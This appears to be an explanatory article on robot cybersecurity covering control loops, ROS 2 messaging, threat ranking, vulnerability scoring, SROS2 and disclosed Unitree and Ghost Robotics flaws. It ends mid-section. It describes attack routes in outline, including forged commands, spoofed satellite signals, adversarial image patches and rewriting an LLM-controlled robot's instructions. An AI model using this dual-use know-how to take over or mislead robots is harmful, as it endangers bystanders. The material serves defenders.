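# Cybersecurity threats to autonomous robots and how AI is used to detect and resist them

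## How an autonomous robot senses, decides and communicates

Robot cybersecurity protects robots from people who try to take them over, feed them false information, copy their data or stop them working. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and drives its own motors without a person steering each movement. Such robots already patrol housing estates and inspect chemical plants. Many of the programs a robot uses to see and walk are trained AI models, which an attacker can mislead. Defenders train other AI models to detect attacks in the robot's data.

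### A four-legged inspection robot

A hypothetical but ordinary example is a 50 kg four-legged robot that walks round an industrial site, photographs gauges and looks for leaks. It carries cameras and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures its acceleration and rotation, and a receiver finds its position using a global navigation satellite system (GNSS) such as GPS. An operator can drive the robot from a tablet over Wi-Fi, and it sends its reports to a cloud account.

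*Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes Argos, a four-legged robot that patrols a residential estate with stereo cameras, LiDAR, an IMU, GNSS and a mobile data connection. The ANYmal D, an industrial inspection robot, weighs 50 kg and walks at up to 1.3 m/s (ANYbotics, *ANYmal Gen. D* data sheet).

At 3 m/s, a speed that some four-legged robots reach, the inspection robot carries ½ × 50 × 3² = 225 joules of kinetic energy. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) compares that to a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 m. Energy grows with the square of speed, so at the ANYmal's 1.3 m/s the same robot would carry about 42 joules. Much of the protection for bystanders therefore comes from a speed limit in software, which anyone who can change the software can remove.

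A wheeled robot that loses power usually rolls to a halt and stays upright, but a walking robot falls if it stops correcting its balance, which it must do between 100 and 1,000 times a second, according to Sabouri. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, another widely used four-legged robot, warns programmers in its *Robot Services* guide that abruptly turning off motor power makes the robot drop.

### Once round the control loop

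A robot repeats one cycle for as long as it runs: measure, estimate, interpret, plan, control, move. The steps run at very different speeds.

An autonomous robot first collects data from its sensors. In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines*, Gao and Awuah-Offei (2026) sent a Spot quadruped robot through a mine with a LiDAR that produced 10 scans a second and an IMU that produced 100 readings a second. Sensors in the robot's leg joints report each joint's angle and speed.

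The **state estimator** combines these readings into a best guess of the robot's position and motion. It uses the IMU to predict how far the robot has moved since the last laser scan, then compares the prediction with the new scan. If the prediction puts a wall 2.00 m away and the LiDAR measures 2.04 m, the 4 cm difference is the residual, and the estimator shifts its guess by part of it. In the mine, the estimator repeated this process 10 times a second, while a separate program matched scans against a stored map to remove slow drift. Balance requires more frequent estimates than navigation. On an ANYmal in *Imitate and Repurpose* (2022), state estimation ran inside a 400 Hz control loop.

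**Perception** identifies what matters to the task in raw data, such as ground, obstacles, people or gauges. Gao and Awuah-Offei used fixed geometric rules to label each laser point as ground or obstacle. Argos adds a learned model that takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It looks for hazards such as blocked fire passages and exposed wiring, and found between 85% and 95% of the representative hazards in tests. An attacker can craft an image that makes such a model answer wrongly, but Yan and colleagues kept the model out of the motion control loop, so a wrong answer would affect the robot's report but not its movement.

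The **planner** chooses a route and then a speed and direction. In the mine, it ran 2.5 times a second. The whole chain, from laser scan to velocity command, took a median of 176 milliseconds. In that time, the robot moved about 9 cm at its top speed of 0.5 m/s; at 3 m/s it would have moved 53 cm. Some newer robots merge perception and planning in a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Gao and Awuah-Offei avoided such models, partly because they can take hundreds of milliseconds to respond even on powerful hardware.

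The **controller** converts a command such as "forward at 0.5 m/s" into leg positions. On many current robots it is a neural network that learned to walk by trial and error in simulation. The controller in *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (Pal, Kolathaya and Ghosal, 2026) reads the joint angles, joint speeds and direction of gravity, and outputs a target angle for each of twelve joints. The controller in *LoComposition* (2026) also receives a height map of the ground around the robot, and runs 50 times a second.

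The **motors** come last. A small circuit at each joint compares the target angle with the actual one and sets the motor's turning force. On the ANYmal, this happens 2,500 times a second, a thousand times as often as the planner ran in the mine. The sensors then measure how the legs moved, and the cycle starts again.

The harm a delay does depends on where in this loop it falls. Sabouri warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs. Yet the Spot in the mine received a new velocity command only every 400 milliseconds and completed all 20 of its test walks, because its own controller kept the legs moving between commands. Those walks covered mild slopes and no stairs, but they suggest that a slow link to the planner or the tablet need not topple a robot that controls its balance on board. Delay inside the balance loop can do more harm.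 In the *LoComposition* simulations, an extra 20 milliseconds raised one walking controller's speed error from 0.19 to 0.26. For a controller with a bouncier gait, which had no foot on the ground about a quarter of the time, the error rose from 0.17 to 0.47.

### How the parts exchange messages

Each of these steps is usually a separate program, often from a different supplier. Many robots connect these programs with ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), an open software framework through which they exchange messages. Despite its name, it is not an operating system like Windows. Its designers, Macenski, Foote and colleagues, let messages flow without a common clock so that a program running at 2.5 Hz can work beside one running at 400 Hz (*Robot Operating System 2*, 2022).

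In ROS 2, a program is a node, and nodes communicate mainly through named channels called topics. On the inspection robot, the LiDAR's node publishes each scan to a topic such as "scan". The state estimator and the obstacle detector subscribe to that topic, so both receive every scan. The planner publishes to a velocity topic, and the walking controller subscribes to it. For jobs that do not suit a continuous stream, ROS 2 has services, which return one reply to each request, and actions, which handle long tasks such as "walk to pump 4", report progress and allow cancellation.

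ROS 2 normally carries data over a messaging standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). Nodes find one another without a central directory. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Discovery* page, a new node advertises itself to all the others on the network that share its domain number, they reply with their own details, and the nodes connect automatically. ROS 2 now also fully supports Zenoh, a lighter protocol, but a DDS product remains the default, according to the documentation's page on *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors*.

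This design makes a robot easy to build and extend, but it also leaves the robot open to forged commands. A subscriber generally does not identify which node sent a message. The ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page presents this as a benefit, because engineers can swap one node for another without changing the rest. It also means that a walking controller will act on a velocity command from any program that manages to publish one. Nodes can run on different computers, so the boundary between the robot's internal system and the network depends on how somebody configured it. ROS 2 can encrypt messages and check who sent them, but these protections are off by default, according to the documentation's *ROS 2 Security* page.

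### Links to the outside

The tablet is the operator's most direct link to the robot. It shows live video and sends driving commands through either the robot's own Wi-Fi access point or the site's network. Boston Dynamics supports both on Spot, as well as a cable connection.

Someone with a cloud account can do almost as much as someone with the tablet. ANYmal robots communicate with a server that may run in the maker's cloud, the customer's cloud or a local network. According to Siemens' *ANYmal API and SDK* page, other software can use the server's interface to start, pause and stop missions, watch live video and steer the robot manually. Someone who stole the password to such an account could therefore control a robot's movements from another country.

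An attacker could use a forged update to replace the robot's software with their own. To prevent this, Boston Dynamics signs each release with a secret key, and Spot checks the signature before installing it. *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), the company's description of these protections, says the customer's administrator uploads the file and chooses when to install it. The inspection robot instead downloads updates from its maker's server, which saves work but adds a connection that someone has to protect.

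Charging can also expose the robot to attack. The ANYmal D needs a minimum amount of light to dock automatically, which suggests that it relies on its cameras to do so. A full charge takes three hours, during which the robot stands still in a known place, often with nobody nearby, and anyone who gets into the building can reach its sockets.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify the damage an attacker can do by three properties. One is confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read the data. A stranger would breach the inspection robot's confidentiality by downloading its camera footage and three-dimensional map of the plant, which a burglar could use to plan a route.

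Integrity means that nobody has tampered with data or software. A false satellite signal that shifts a robot's estimated position by two metres breaks integrity, and could send it off the edge of a loading dock even though all its software works as designed.

Availability means that data and functions are there when the robot needs them. If an attacker floods a walking robot's onboard computer with messages, the commands that keep the robot upright may arrive too late, which can do as much harm as if they never arrived.

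An attack on an office computer usually leads to a loss of money, privacy or working time. On a robot, a breach of integrity or availability can cause a 50 kg machine to hit somebody, so a security failure can also be a safety failure. Ordinary safety engineering does not fully cover this case, because it mostly estimates how often parts fail by chance, whereas attacks are deliberate. Sabouri points out that a four-legged robot has less margin for error while a leg is in the air, so a smaller disturbance can bring it down if timed to that moment.

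Safety devices can become targets. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* guide describes an optional software stop for Spot. The operator's device must check in at regular intervals, and the robot turns off motor power if the check-ins stop. This protects people when an operator loses contact, but it also means that someone could disable the robot by jamming the radio link, without needing a password. Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to use a gentler setting where they can, in which the robot stops and sits down before the power goes off. However, sitting down requires working control software, which an intruder may have altered. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* page warns that a powered Spot may flail its legs to keep its balance when someone lifts it, so a bystander cannot safely grab it either.

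### How a detector learns to recognise an attack

No set of preventive security measures is perfect, so defenders also watch for intruders who get past them. An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a system's data and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. *ROSpace* (Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) divides it into a monitor, which collects the data, and a detector, which checks them for those signs. Most commercial detectors use fixed rules, such as "raise an alarm if an unknown node publishes to the velocity topic". Rules are easy to understand but cover only what somebody anticipated, so researchers turned to machine learning.

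To train a detector, engineers cut a recording into short windows, perhaps one second each, and describe each window by a list of numbers called features: messages per second on each topic, processor load, number of active nodes, and size of the residual. The next step depends on the kind of detector.

A classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the finished model then scores windows that were not in the training data. To produce labelled examples, Puccetti and colleagues used a ROS 2 computer of the kind that processes camera images in tram carriages. Over four days they alternated normal running with six attacks, three of them specific to ROS 2, and collected more than 30 million labelled data points with up to 482 features each.

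An anomaly detector needs only normal data for training. It might learn, for example, that the velocity topic carries two or three messages a second while the processor is about half busy. It then gives a high score to any time window that differs greatly from that pattern. It can therefore catch a new kind of attack, which a classifier may miss if the attack looks unlike its training examples. However, harmless but unusual events, such as the robot's first walk across deep gravel or the appearance of a new Wi-Fi access point, may also set off the alarm. Puccetti and colleagues note that the method also assumes an attack visibly changes the features. The detector will miss an attack that keeps every feature in its usual range.

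Both kinds of detector output a score, and an engineer sets the threshold above which a score becomes an alarm. Suppose the inspection robot patrols for two hours, or 7,200 one-second windows, and an attack is under way in 100 of them:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack windows (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Normal windows (7,100) | 71 | 7,029 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 90 / 100 = 90%. The false positive rate is the share of normal data that it wrongly flags, 71 / 7,100 = 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 90 / (90 + 71) = 56%. Nearly half of the alarms can therefore be false even at a 1% false positive rate, because normal windows far outnumber attack windows. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten missed windows but add false alarms, while raising it would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

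None of these three numbers measures how quickly the detector raises its first alarm. Puccetti and colleagues alternated normal operation with attacks partly to measure this delay. A robot moving at 3 m/s travels six metres under attack if the detector takes two seconds to respond.

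## Listing the ways in and ranking the threats

A robot with a dozen sensors and connections has more weak points than its owner can secure at once. Defenders decide where to start by using a threat model, which is a ranked list of what an attacker could do to the robot. They build it in a fixed order, identifying what to protect, where an attacker could get in, where the attacker would have to be, and what a successful attack would do, and then ranking the threats.

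### From assets to consequences

**What to protect.** The people who work near the inspection robot come first, followed by the robot's ability to balance and steer, its map and camera footage, and its passwords and keys. The accuracy of its reports also needs protection, because a robot that reports a leaking valve as sound endangers even people who never go near it. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, advises owners to treat a robot as a networked device with cameras, microphones, radios, cloud links and motors. On that view, the rest of the site's network needs protection too, because an intruder who controls the robot may reach other computers through it.

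A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send data to it or extract data from it. Login pages and network ports are obvious examples. Sensors are easier to forget, but an attacker can send data to a LiDAR without a password because it measures suitable laser light from any source.

Listing the ways into the robot layer by layer helps to avoid gaps. In *SoK*, a review of humanoid robot security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) sorted 39 known attacks into seven layers: physical hardware, sensing, data processing, middleware (message systems such as ROS 2), decision-making, applications, and the social interface through which people talk to the robot. For the inspection robot, the same process identifies these possible points of attack: the sockets and charging dock, the four kinds of sensor, the onboard computer's timing, the ROS 2 topics, the trained models,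 the tablet, the cloud account and the update service.

The attacks available to someone depend on where they are. An attacker on the internet can try thousands of robots from another country. An attacker using radio has to be within range, such as in the car park or the building next door. Someone with a line of sight can shine a laser at the LiDAR or leave a printed sign where the camera will see it. Staff, contractors and burglars can touch the robot itself. In a supply-chain attack, somebody tampers with a part, a software package or a trained model before it reaches the robot, which may affect every customer even if the attacker never goes near their sites. An attacker can also combine positions. For example, an intruder who takes over an office computer from abroad may then be on the same Wi-Fi network as the robot.

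**Physical effects of an attack.** *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns the damage a robot may do to its surroundings, from security, which aims to stop the surroundings from disturbing the robot. A threat model has to trace each attack from the security failure to the physical result. *CPExploiter*, by Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues, found that 76.3% of studies of cyberattacks on drones and similar vehicles confirmed a software flaw without testing whether exploiting it had a meaningful physical effect. A forged "forward" command may have far less effect on a robot that independently stops for obstacles than on one that doesn't, so defenders need to work out the effect on their own machine.

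### Six threats to the inspection robot

Surve and colleagues rank attacks by multiplying each one's likelihood, from 0 to 1, by its impact. They score impact as 0 for negligible consequences, 0.2 for a minor disruption, 0.4 for lost functions, 0.6 for a major failure, 0.8 for danger to people or property, and 1.0 for a catastrophe.

The table applies this formula to the inspection robot. The numbers are illustrative guesses for a fenced site with shared Wi-Fi, where ROS 2 security is off and only a password protects the cloud account. Spoofing means sending a false signal or message that the receiver accepts as real.

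| Threat | Attacker's position | Effect on people and the task | Likelihood × impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cloud password | Internet | Intruder steers the robot into someone, cancels inspections or copies footage | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Forged velocity command | Radio range | Robot hits a person or walks off a ledge | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Device plugged into a socket at the dock | Physical contact | Intruder removes the speed limit or alters reports | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
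| Spoofed satellite signal | Radio range | Robot leaves its route, may fall from a loading dock, and inspects the wrong equipment | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Tampered software update | Supply chain | Intruder controls every robot of that model | 0.1 × 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Printed patch beside a gauge | Line of sight | Robot misreads the gauge, and a dangerous fault goes unreported | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 |

The top four threats have the same impact, so their order depends only on likelihood, which is harder to estimate. If adding a second login step to the cloud account cuts the likelihood of the stolen-password attack from 0.5 to 0.1, its score falls to 0.08 and it drops to fifth place. Forged commands then become the most urgent problem, so defenders need to rank the threats again after each fix.

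Multiplication can also rank a rare disaster too low. The tampered update scores a quarter as much as the stolen password, even though it could affect every robot of that model on the same day. The owner of one robot might accept that ranking, but a company with 200 of them might reasonably deal first with any threat whose impact is 1.0, whatever its score.

Guesses about attackers' skill also go out of date. The security firm IOActive (2026) argues that AI has removed the need for the specialist knowledge that once limited attacks on robots. If so, any attack that depends on finding a new flaw is now more likely.

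### What the known flaws look like

Published flaws offer some evidence about which ways in are common. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they run on. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, of data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and only eight describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

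Most of those records concern drones or AI software. For the 255 that concern robots specifically, the group found that:

- 167 (65.5%) were open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user;
- 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, against 90% for AI software;
- 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement.

These figures give some support for ranking network attacks above the dock socket, but they are weak evidence of likelihood because a record shows only that somebody found and published a flaw. The group stresses that its safety judgements do not describe proven attacks. Researchers who mostly test network connections will mostly find network flaws. A maker may also repair a flaw without announcing it, so the lack of a confirmed fix does not prove that the flaw is still open.

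The security firm VicOne helped to build the database. The researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 also organise the Robotic Hacking Community's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the community's profile on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests. VicOne calls the community "vendor-neutral". Because VicOne sells security, it has an interest in robots looking unsafe. That interest is more likely to affect how many flaws were judged dangerous (81) than how many were recorded.

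A security firm also started an earlier list, which Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* presented as a community effort. In a reply on the Open Robotics forum, Joe objected that robot developers should instead report flaws to the general CVE system so that everyone could reuse existing tools. CVE gives each disclosed vulnerability a public identifier. This matters to a site owner because a scanner that looks up CVE numbers will miss a flaw that appears only in a specialist list.

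Totals from different lists are hard to compare. Sabouri says the Alias Robotics database contains more than 1,000 robot vulnerabilities, about four times the number of robot records in the new database. But Alias Robotics invited entries for weaknesses as well as vulnerabilities.

### Scoring the severity of one flaw

Security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10, to decide which to fix first. The base score adds a part for exploitability and a part for impact. Exploitability reflects how close the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, and whether it needs an account or a user's help. Impact reflects the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but version 3 does not include a measure of injury.

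Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, proposed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to fill that gap. The team came from Alias Robotics and IOActive. For a flaw whose effects stay within the component that contains it, their formula is:

score = exploitability × age + 6.42 × (data impact + 1.2 × safety), up to a maximum of 10

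The safety value is 0 for no physical hazard, 0.15 for a hazard to the surroundings and 0.35 for a hazard to people. The age value rises from 1.0 for a new flaw to 1.5 for one that has been public for more than three years.

CVSS and RVSS give different scores to a flaw in the VGo, a telepresence robot on wheels, that let an attacker on a neighbouring network inject commands. CVSS scores exploitability at 2.84 and impact at 5.87. The total, 8.71, rounds up to 8.8, or "high". RVSS raises exploitability by a tenth, to 3.12, because the flaw had been public for up to a year, and this brings the total to 9.0. It then adds 1.16 points for a hazard to the surroundings, which takes the score past the maximum, so the flaw gets 10, or "critical". A hazard to people would have added 2.70 points.

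This example also shows a weakness in RVSS. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues describe the VGo as a slow machine that poses little danger, yet its flaw gets the same score as one that could let an intruder disable the safety mechanisms on Universal Robots' industrial arms. When many flaws reach the maximum, the score cannot be used to rank them. The age term is also questionable, because it penalises makers for leaving old flaws open even though a flaw does not become more harmful with age. The paper also gives three different weights, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, for a flaw between one and three years old.

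RVSS's more useful change may be how it weights the attacker's position. CVSS gives physical access a weight of 0.2 and internet access 0.85, because it assumes that computers stand in restricted rooms. RVSS raises the weight for physical access to 0.62 when a robot is in a public place. It can also lower a score. For a missing login check on small Robotis robots, mostly toys and teaching machines, the score fell from 9.1 to 7.7, largely because an attacker would usually need access to a private building first.

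CVSS is still used for robots. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) uses version 3.1 to rate a missing login check that let anyone on the same network rewrite the instructions given to a social robot's language model. The resulting score is 6.5, or "medium". It reflects a loss of integrity but does not account for what the robot might then say or do to someone.

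CVSS 4.0 includes a safety value, but *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) points out that this value does not directly change the base score, and concludes that CVSS alone is not enough to set priorities for industrial equipment. Office IT teams can combine CVSS with EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and KEV, a US government list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. Research supports this combination for ordinary IT, but the combination does not account for conditions at an industrial site.

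These scores cannot replace the threat model. A spoofed satellite signal can work without exploiting a programming error, so there may be no CVE entry to score. CVSS also has no category for an attacker who points a laser at a LiDAR sensor from across the yard.

### Assessing a whole robot

Surve and colleagues tried to score entire robots instead of single flaws. They narrowed 530 papers to 89, from which they drew the 39 attacks and 35 defences. Their method, RISK-MAP, estimates how much of the threat a robot's defences cover:

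1. Calculate the severity of each attack, as likelihood times impact.
2. Remove attacks that do not apply to the robot. A machine without a microphone, for example, cannot receive hidden voice commands.
3. For each defence, multiply how well it can work against an attack by how fully the maker has installed it.
4. Combine the defences against each attack, then average the results over all attacks, giving severe ones more weight.

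Suppose the inspection robot has two defences against forged velocity commands. Message authentication would stop 75% of these attacks if fully installed, but the maker has only half installed it, so its effectiveness is taken as 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The intrusion detector is fully installed and has an effectiveness of 0.5. The share of attacks that gets past both is (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.31, so the robot's coverage against this attack is about 69%.

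That calculation assumes the defences fail independently. An intruder with full control of the onboard computer might switch off both at once, which would make the real coverage lower.

Surve and colleagues applied the method to three humanoids. Digit scored 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper 39.9%. The G1 EDU was mainly vulnerable to unauthorised commands through its programming interface, and Pepper to replay attacks, in which someone records genuine messages and resends them later. Digit's defences were strongest in decision-making, but it remained vulnerable to attacks on the timing of its computations. All three robots had weak protection for their physical hardware. The team also traced how an attack might spread between layers, and found that the riskiest paths mostly ran from sensing to data processing and then to decision-making.

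Surve and colleagues worked from data sheets and official documentation and did not attack the robots, so their scores reflect the documents more than the robots themselves. To test the effect of uncertainty, they varied the inputs by up to 25% in 1,000 simulated runs, which produced margins of about three to four percentage points. Those margins do not cover the possibility that a manufacturer's documents are wrong.

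Sabouri met the same difficulty when comparing six makes of four-legged robot. ANYmal received a cautious rating because its maker publishes little about its security, and its actual security may be better. Surve and colleagues also warn against using their results to rank robots, because a simple robot can score well just by lacking the parts that attackers target. Their method is more useful for finding the weakest layer of one robot.

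### Demonstrations and real attacks

Much of the evidence behind such assessments comes from other machines. Many of the 39 attacks in the humanoid review were demonstrated on cars, drones or industrial arms, and Surve and colleagues argued that humanoids with similar parts would be vulnerable too. Sabouri classed only 15 of the 130 sources in the four-legged robot survey as peer-reviewed work with direct tests on such robots.

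Evidence of malicious use is scarcer still. As of 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. Sabouri describes the period since 2023 as a shift towards "active exploitation of deployed quadruped platforms", but the survey's cases from those years are disclosed flaws and researchers' demonstrations. Even a flaw that exposes many machines may go unused. When a researcher showed in 2026 that he could command other people's Shark robot vacuums, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that there was no public evidence that criminals had done the same.

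In a survey of ROS users, 9% of respondents had seen an attack. This figure cannot be converted into a yearly risk for each robot, because it is a share of people, and several of them may have seen the same incident.

In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse at their owners through the speakers, ABC News in Australia reported that October. Ecovacs blamed login details that owners had reused from other websites. The intruders did not need to find a new flaw or visit the houses. A stolen cloud password ranks first on the inspection robot's list for the same reason.

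More attacks probably occur than are publicly reported. Companies have little reason to publicise break-ins, and a robot that walks into a wall after a forged command looks much like one with a faulty sensor. Unless the site records who sent each command, its staff may repair the robot without ever learning that someone attacked it.

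## Securing the robot's network, software and cloud account

An intruder can carry out the top two attacks on the inspection robot, stealing a cloud password and forging a velocity command, without touching it. Ordinary computer security can block most attacks of this kind with secret keys, access rules, signatures and firewalls. Many robot makers have omitted these measures or applied them incompletely, partly because each one reduces speed or convenience to some extent.

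### Messages on the local network

ROS 2 nodes connect automatically, so if ROS 2 security is off, a laptop on the robot's network can steer the robot. The walking controller will treat the laptop's velocity commands like the planner's. With security on, authentication would verify the laptop's identity, and authorisation would check whether it may publish to the velocity command topic. Changing the robot's domain number does not replace either check, because the number only separates traffic and is not a secret.

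The Go2, a small four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, lacked both protections. GCVE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026), the public record of CVE-2026-27509, rates the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10. Anyone on the same network could send the robot a program without logging in. When someone pressed a particular button on the hand controller, the program ran with full control of the robot's computer, and restarting the robot did not remove it.

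Laflamme (2026) writes in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that he and Ruikai Peng found the flaw two days after their robot arrived. A newer version of Unitree's software hid the vulnerable topic, which stopped their attack, but they reached the same faulty code through the robot's phone app that same day. Unitree told Laflamme that version 1.1.13, released in February 2026, contains patches. He expects the messaging flaw to remain in the EDU version because of what that product is for.

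### Keys and permissions for each program

SROS2 is a set of tools for switching on the security features of DDS. In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, described how it works. On the inspection robot, the owner would:

1. Create a certificate authority, which is a secret key for signing documents that the robot's programs will trust, and store it away from the robot.
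2. Give each program a private key and a certificate. The certificate links the program's name to a matching public key and carries the authority's signature.
3. Write a governance file with rules for the whole system, such as "admit only programs with a valid certificate" and "encrypt every message".
4. Write a permission file for each program, listing the topics it may use, and sign both kinds of file.
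5. Copy each program's files to the computer that runs it, and restart the program.

The permission files might contain these rules:

| Program | May publish | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR driver | Laser scans | Nothing |
| State estimator | Position | Laser scans, IMU and joint readings |
| Planner | Velocity commands | Position, obstacles |
| Walking controller | Joint targets | Velocity commands, position |

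When two programs connect, each checks the other's certificate, and they agree on a key for encrypting their messages. The encryption also reveals any change to a message in transit. A stranger's laptop has no certificate, so the robot's programs reject its connection. An attacker who takes over the LiDAR driver can still falsify laser scans but should not be able to send velocity commands.

#### How much delay encryption adds

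Encryption can delay messages. In tests on a wired network, *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) found that SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some cases, and that the extra delay grew with message size. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two computers, cut the delay by more than half in the best case. But a VPN does not limit which topics a program can use, so an attacker who took over the LiDAR driver could still steer the robot.

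Those tests used an early version of ROS 2. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured DDS security on medical equipment and found the extra delay most noticeable for small messages, such as 32-byte ones. Encrypting and checking a message takes a fixed amount of time, however short the message is. Sending several messages as one batch spreads that time across them. The two results are compatible if encryption adds both a fixed delay per message and a delay per byte. On the inspection robot, the fixed delay would matter most for short, frequent commands and the per-byte delay for camera images.

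How much encryption delay affects a robot's movement depends on how often the control loop runs. If encryption adds one millisecond to each message, it hardly affects a planner that sends a command every 400 milliseconds, but it uses up 40% of each cycle in a balance loop that runs 400 times a second. Engineers can avoid the problem by running the balance loop inside a single program, so that its data never crosses the network.

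#### Weaknesses of SROS2

Deng and colleagues built a formal model of ROS 2 communication and searched it automatically for sequences of events that broke its security rules. They found four flaws, which they confirmed in simulation and on physical robots. An attacker who controlled one robot in a fleet and held its valid certificate could read and publish to forbidden topics, shut down the whole system or make other robots crash.

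According to Sabouri, one flaw let a program keep its access after the owner revoked its certificate. *Secure SROS2*, the research team's project page, reports that the ROS 2 developers added the team's suggested fix in July 2022. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* describes the fix as a list of certificates that programs should no longer accept.

Cutting off a compromised program can still be slow. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, tested the Humble version of ROS 2 and found only two ways to cancel a program's credentials. The owner could wait for them to expire, or replace the security files on every machine and restart the programs. Xia and colleagues also found that:

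- another program can use leaked credentials if it adopts a name that they allow;
- a malicious program can start a second program that escapes the first one's restrictions;
- even with SROS2 on, a subscriber cannot tell which of several authorised programs sent a message;
- a connection to older ROS 1 software, which has no comparable security, can give an attacker a way round SROS2.

The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the team's reports. These attacks start from a program already inside the system, which is realistic because 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects the team examined used packages from outside developers.

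DDS products can also contain errors. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-24012 Detail* says some suppliers' products checked signed permission files incorrectly. An attacker with a valid certificate could exploit this to take full control of the messaging system. OSV's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025) traces a closely related flaw to misuse of a common encryption library. An owner therefore needs to ask which DDS product the robot uses and whether its supplier has fixed these flaws.

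*SROS2* (2022), which presents the tools, warns that people can make mistakes when distributing access files because the system is complex. For example, if the planner's permission file omits the velocity topic, the robot will not walk, and a hurried engineer may respond by allowing every program to use every topic.

Most of these weaknesses help an attacker who already holds a valid certificate or controls a program on the robot. SROS2 still keeps out someone who has only joined the Wi-Fi, so it is worth using against the forged velocity commands in the threat table.

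### Bluetooth setup

A new robot does not have the site's Wi-Fi password, so the owner often sends it from a phone over Bluetooth. This setup channel is hard to protect because the robot has to accept the message before it has any connection to its owner.

In 2025, researchers found that several Unitree models protected this channel with one key shared by every robot. The affected models include the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*). Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could combine it with a programming error to take over others within Bluetooth range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that the flaws were still present on 20 September 2025.

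The usual remedy is to give each robot a different key, but the maker also has to control who can obtain each one. In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed another way to take over a G1 EDU by Bluetooth. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. An attacker could then use the key and other programming errors to take full control.

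Laflamme says the attack can spread, because a compromised G1 could attack another in range. He tested this on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026. An attacker using the cloud route would now need an account linked to the robot, or a key obtained earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The robot's own software also needed fixing, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, is said to block the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

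A safer setup process would start only after someone pressed a button on the robot, and would turn Bluetooth off after a few minutes. The drawback is that someone would have to walk to each robot whenever the site changed its Wi-Fi password. The maker would also need a reliable way to transfer ownership when a customer sold a robot.

### The operator's tablet

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. In October 2025, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reported that the link between the robot and its control tablet was neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker could record genuine commands, imitate the tablet and take full control of the robot. INCIBE gave this flaw a severity score of 9.2. The robot also accepted devices plugged into its sockets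 without requiring a login, and researchers recovered encrypted Wi-Fi and login credentials from its app.

Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more flaws, in version 5.5.0 of the app:

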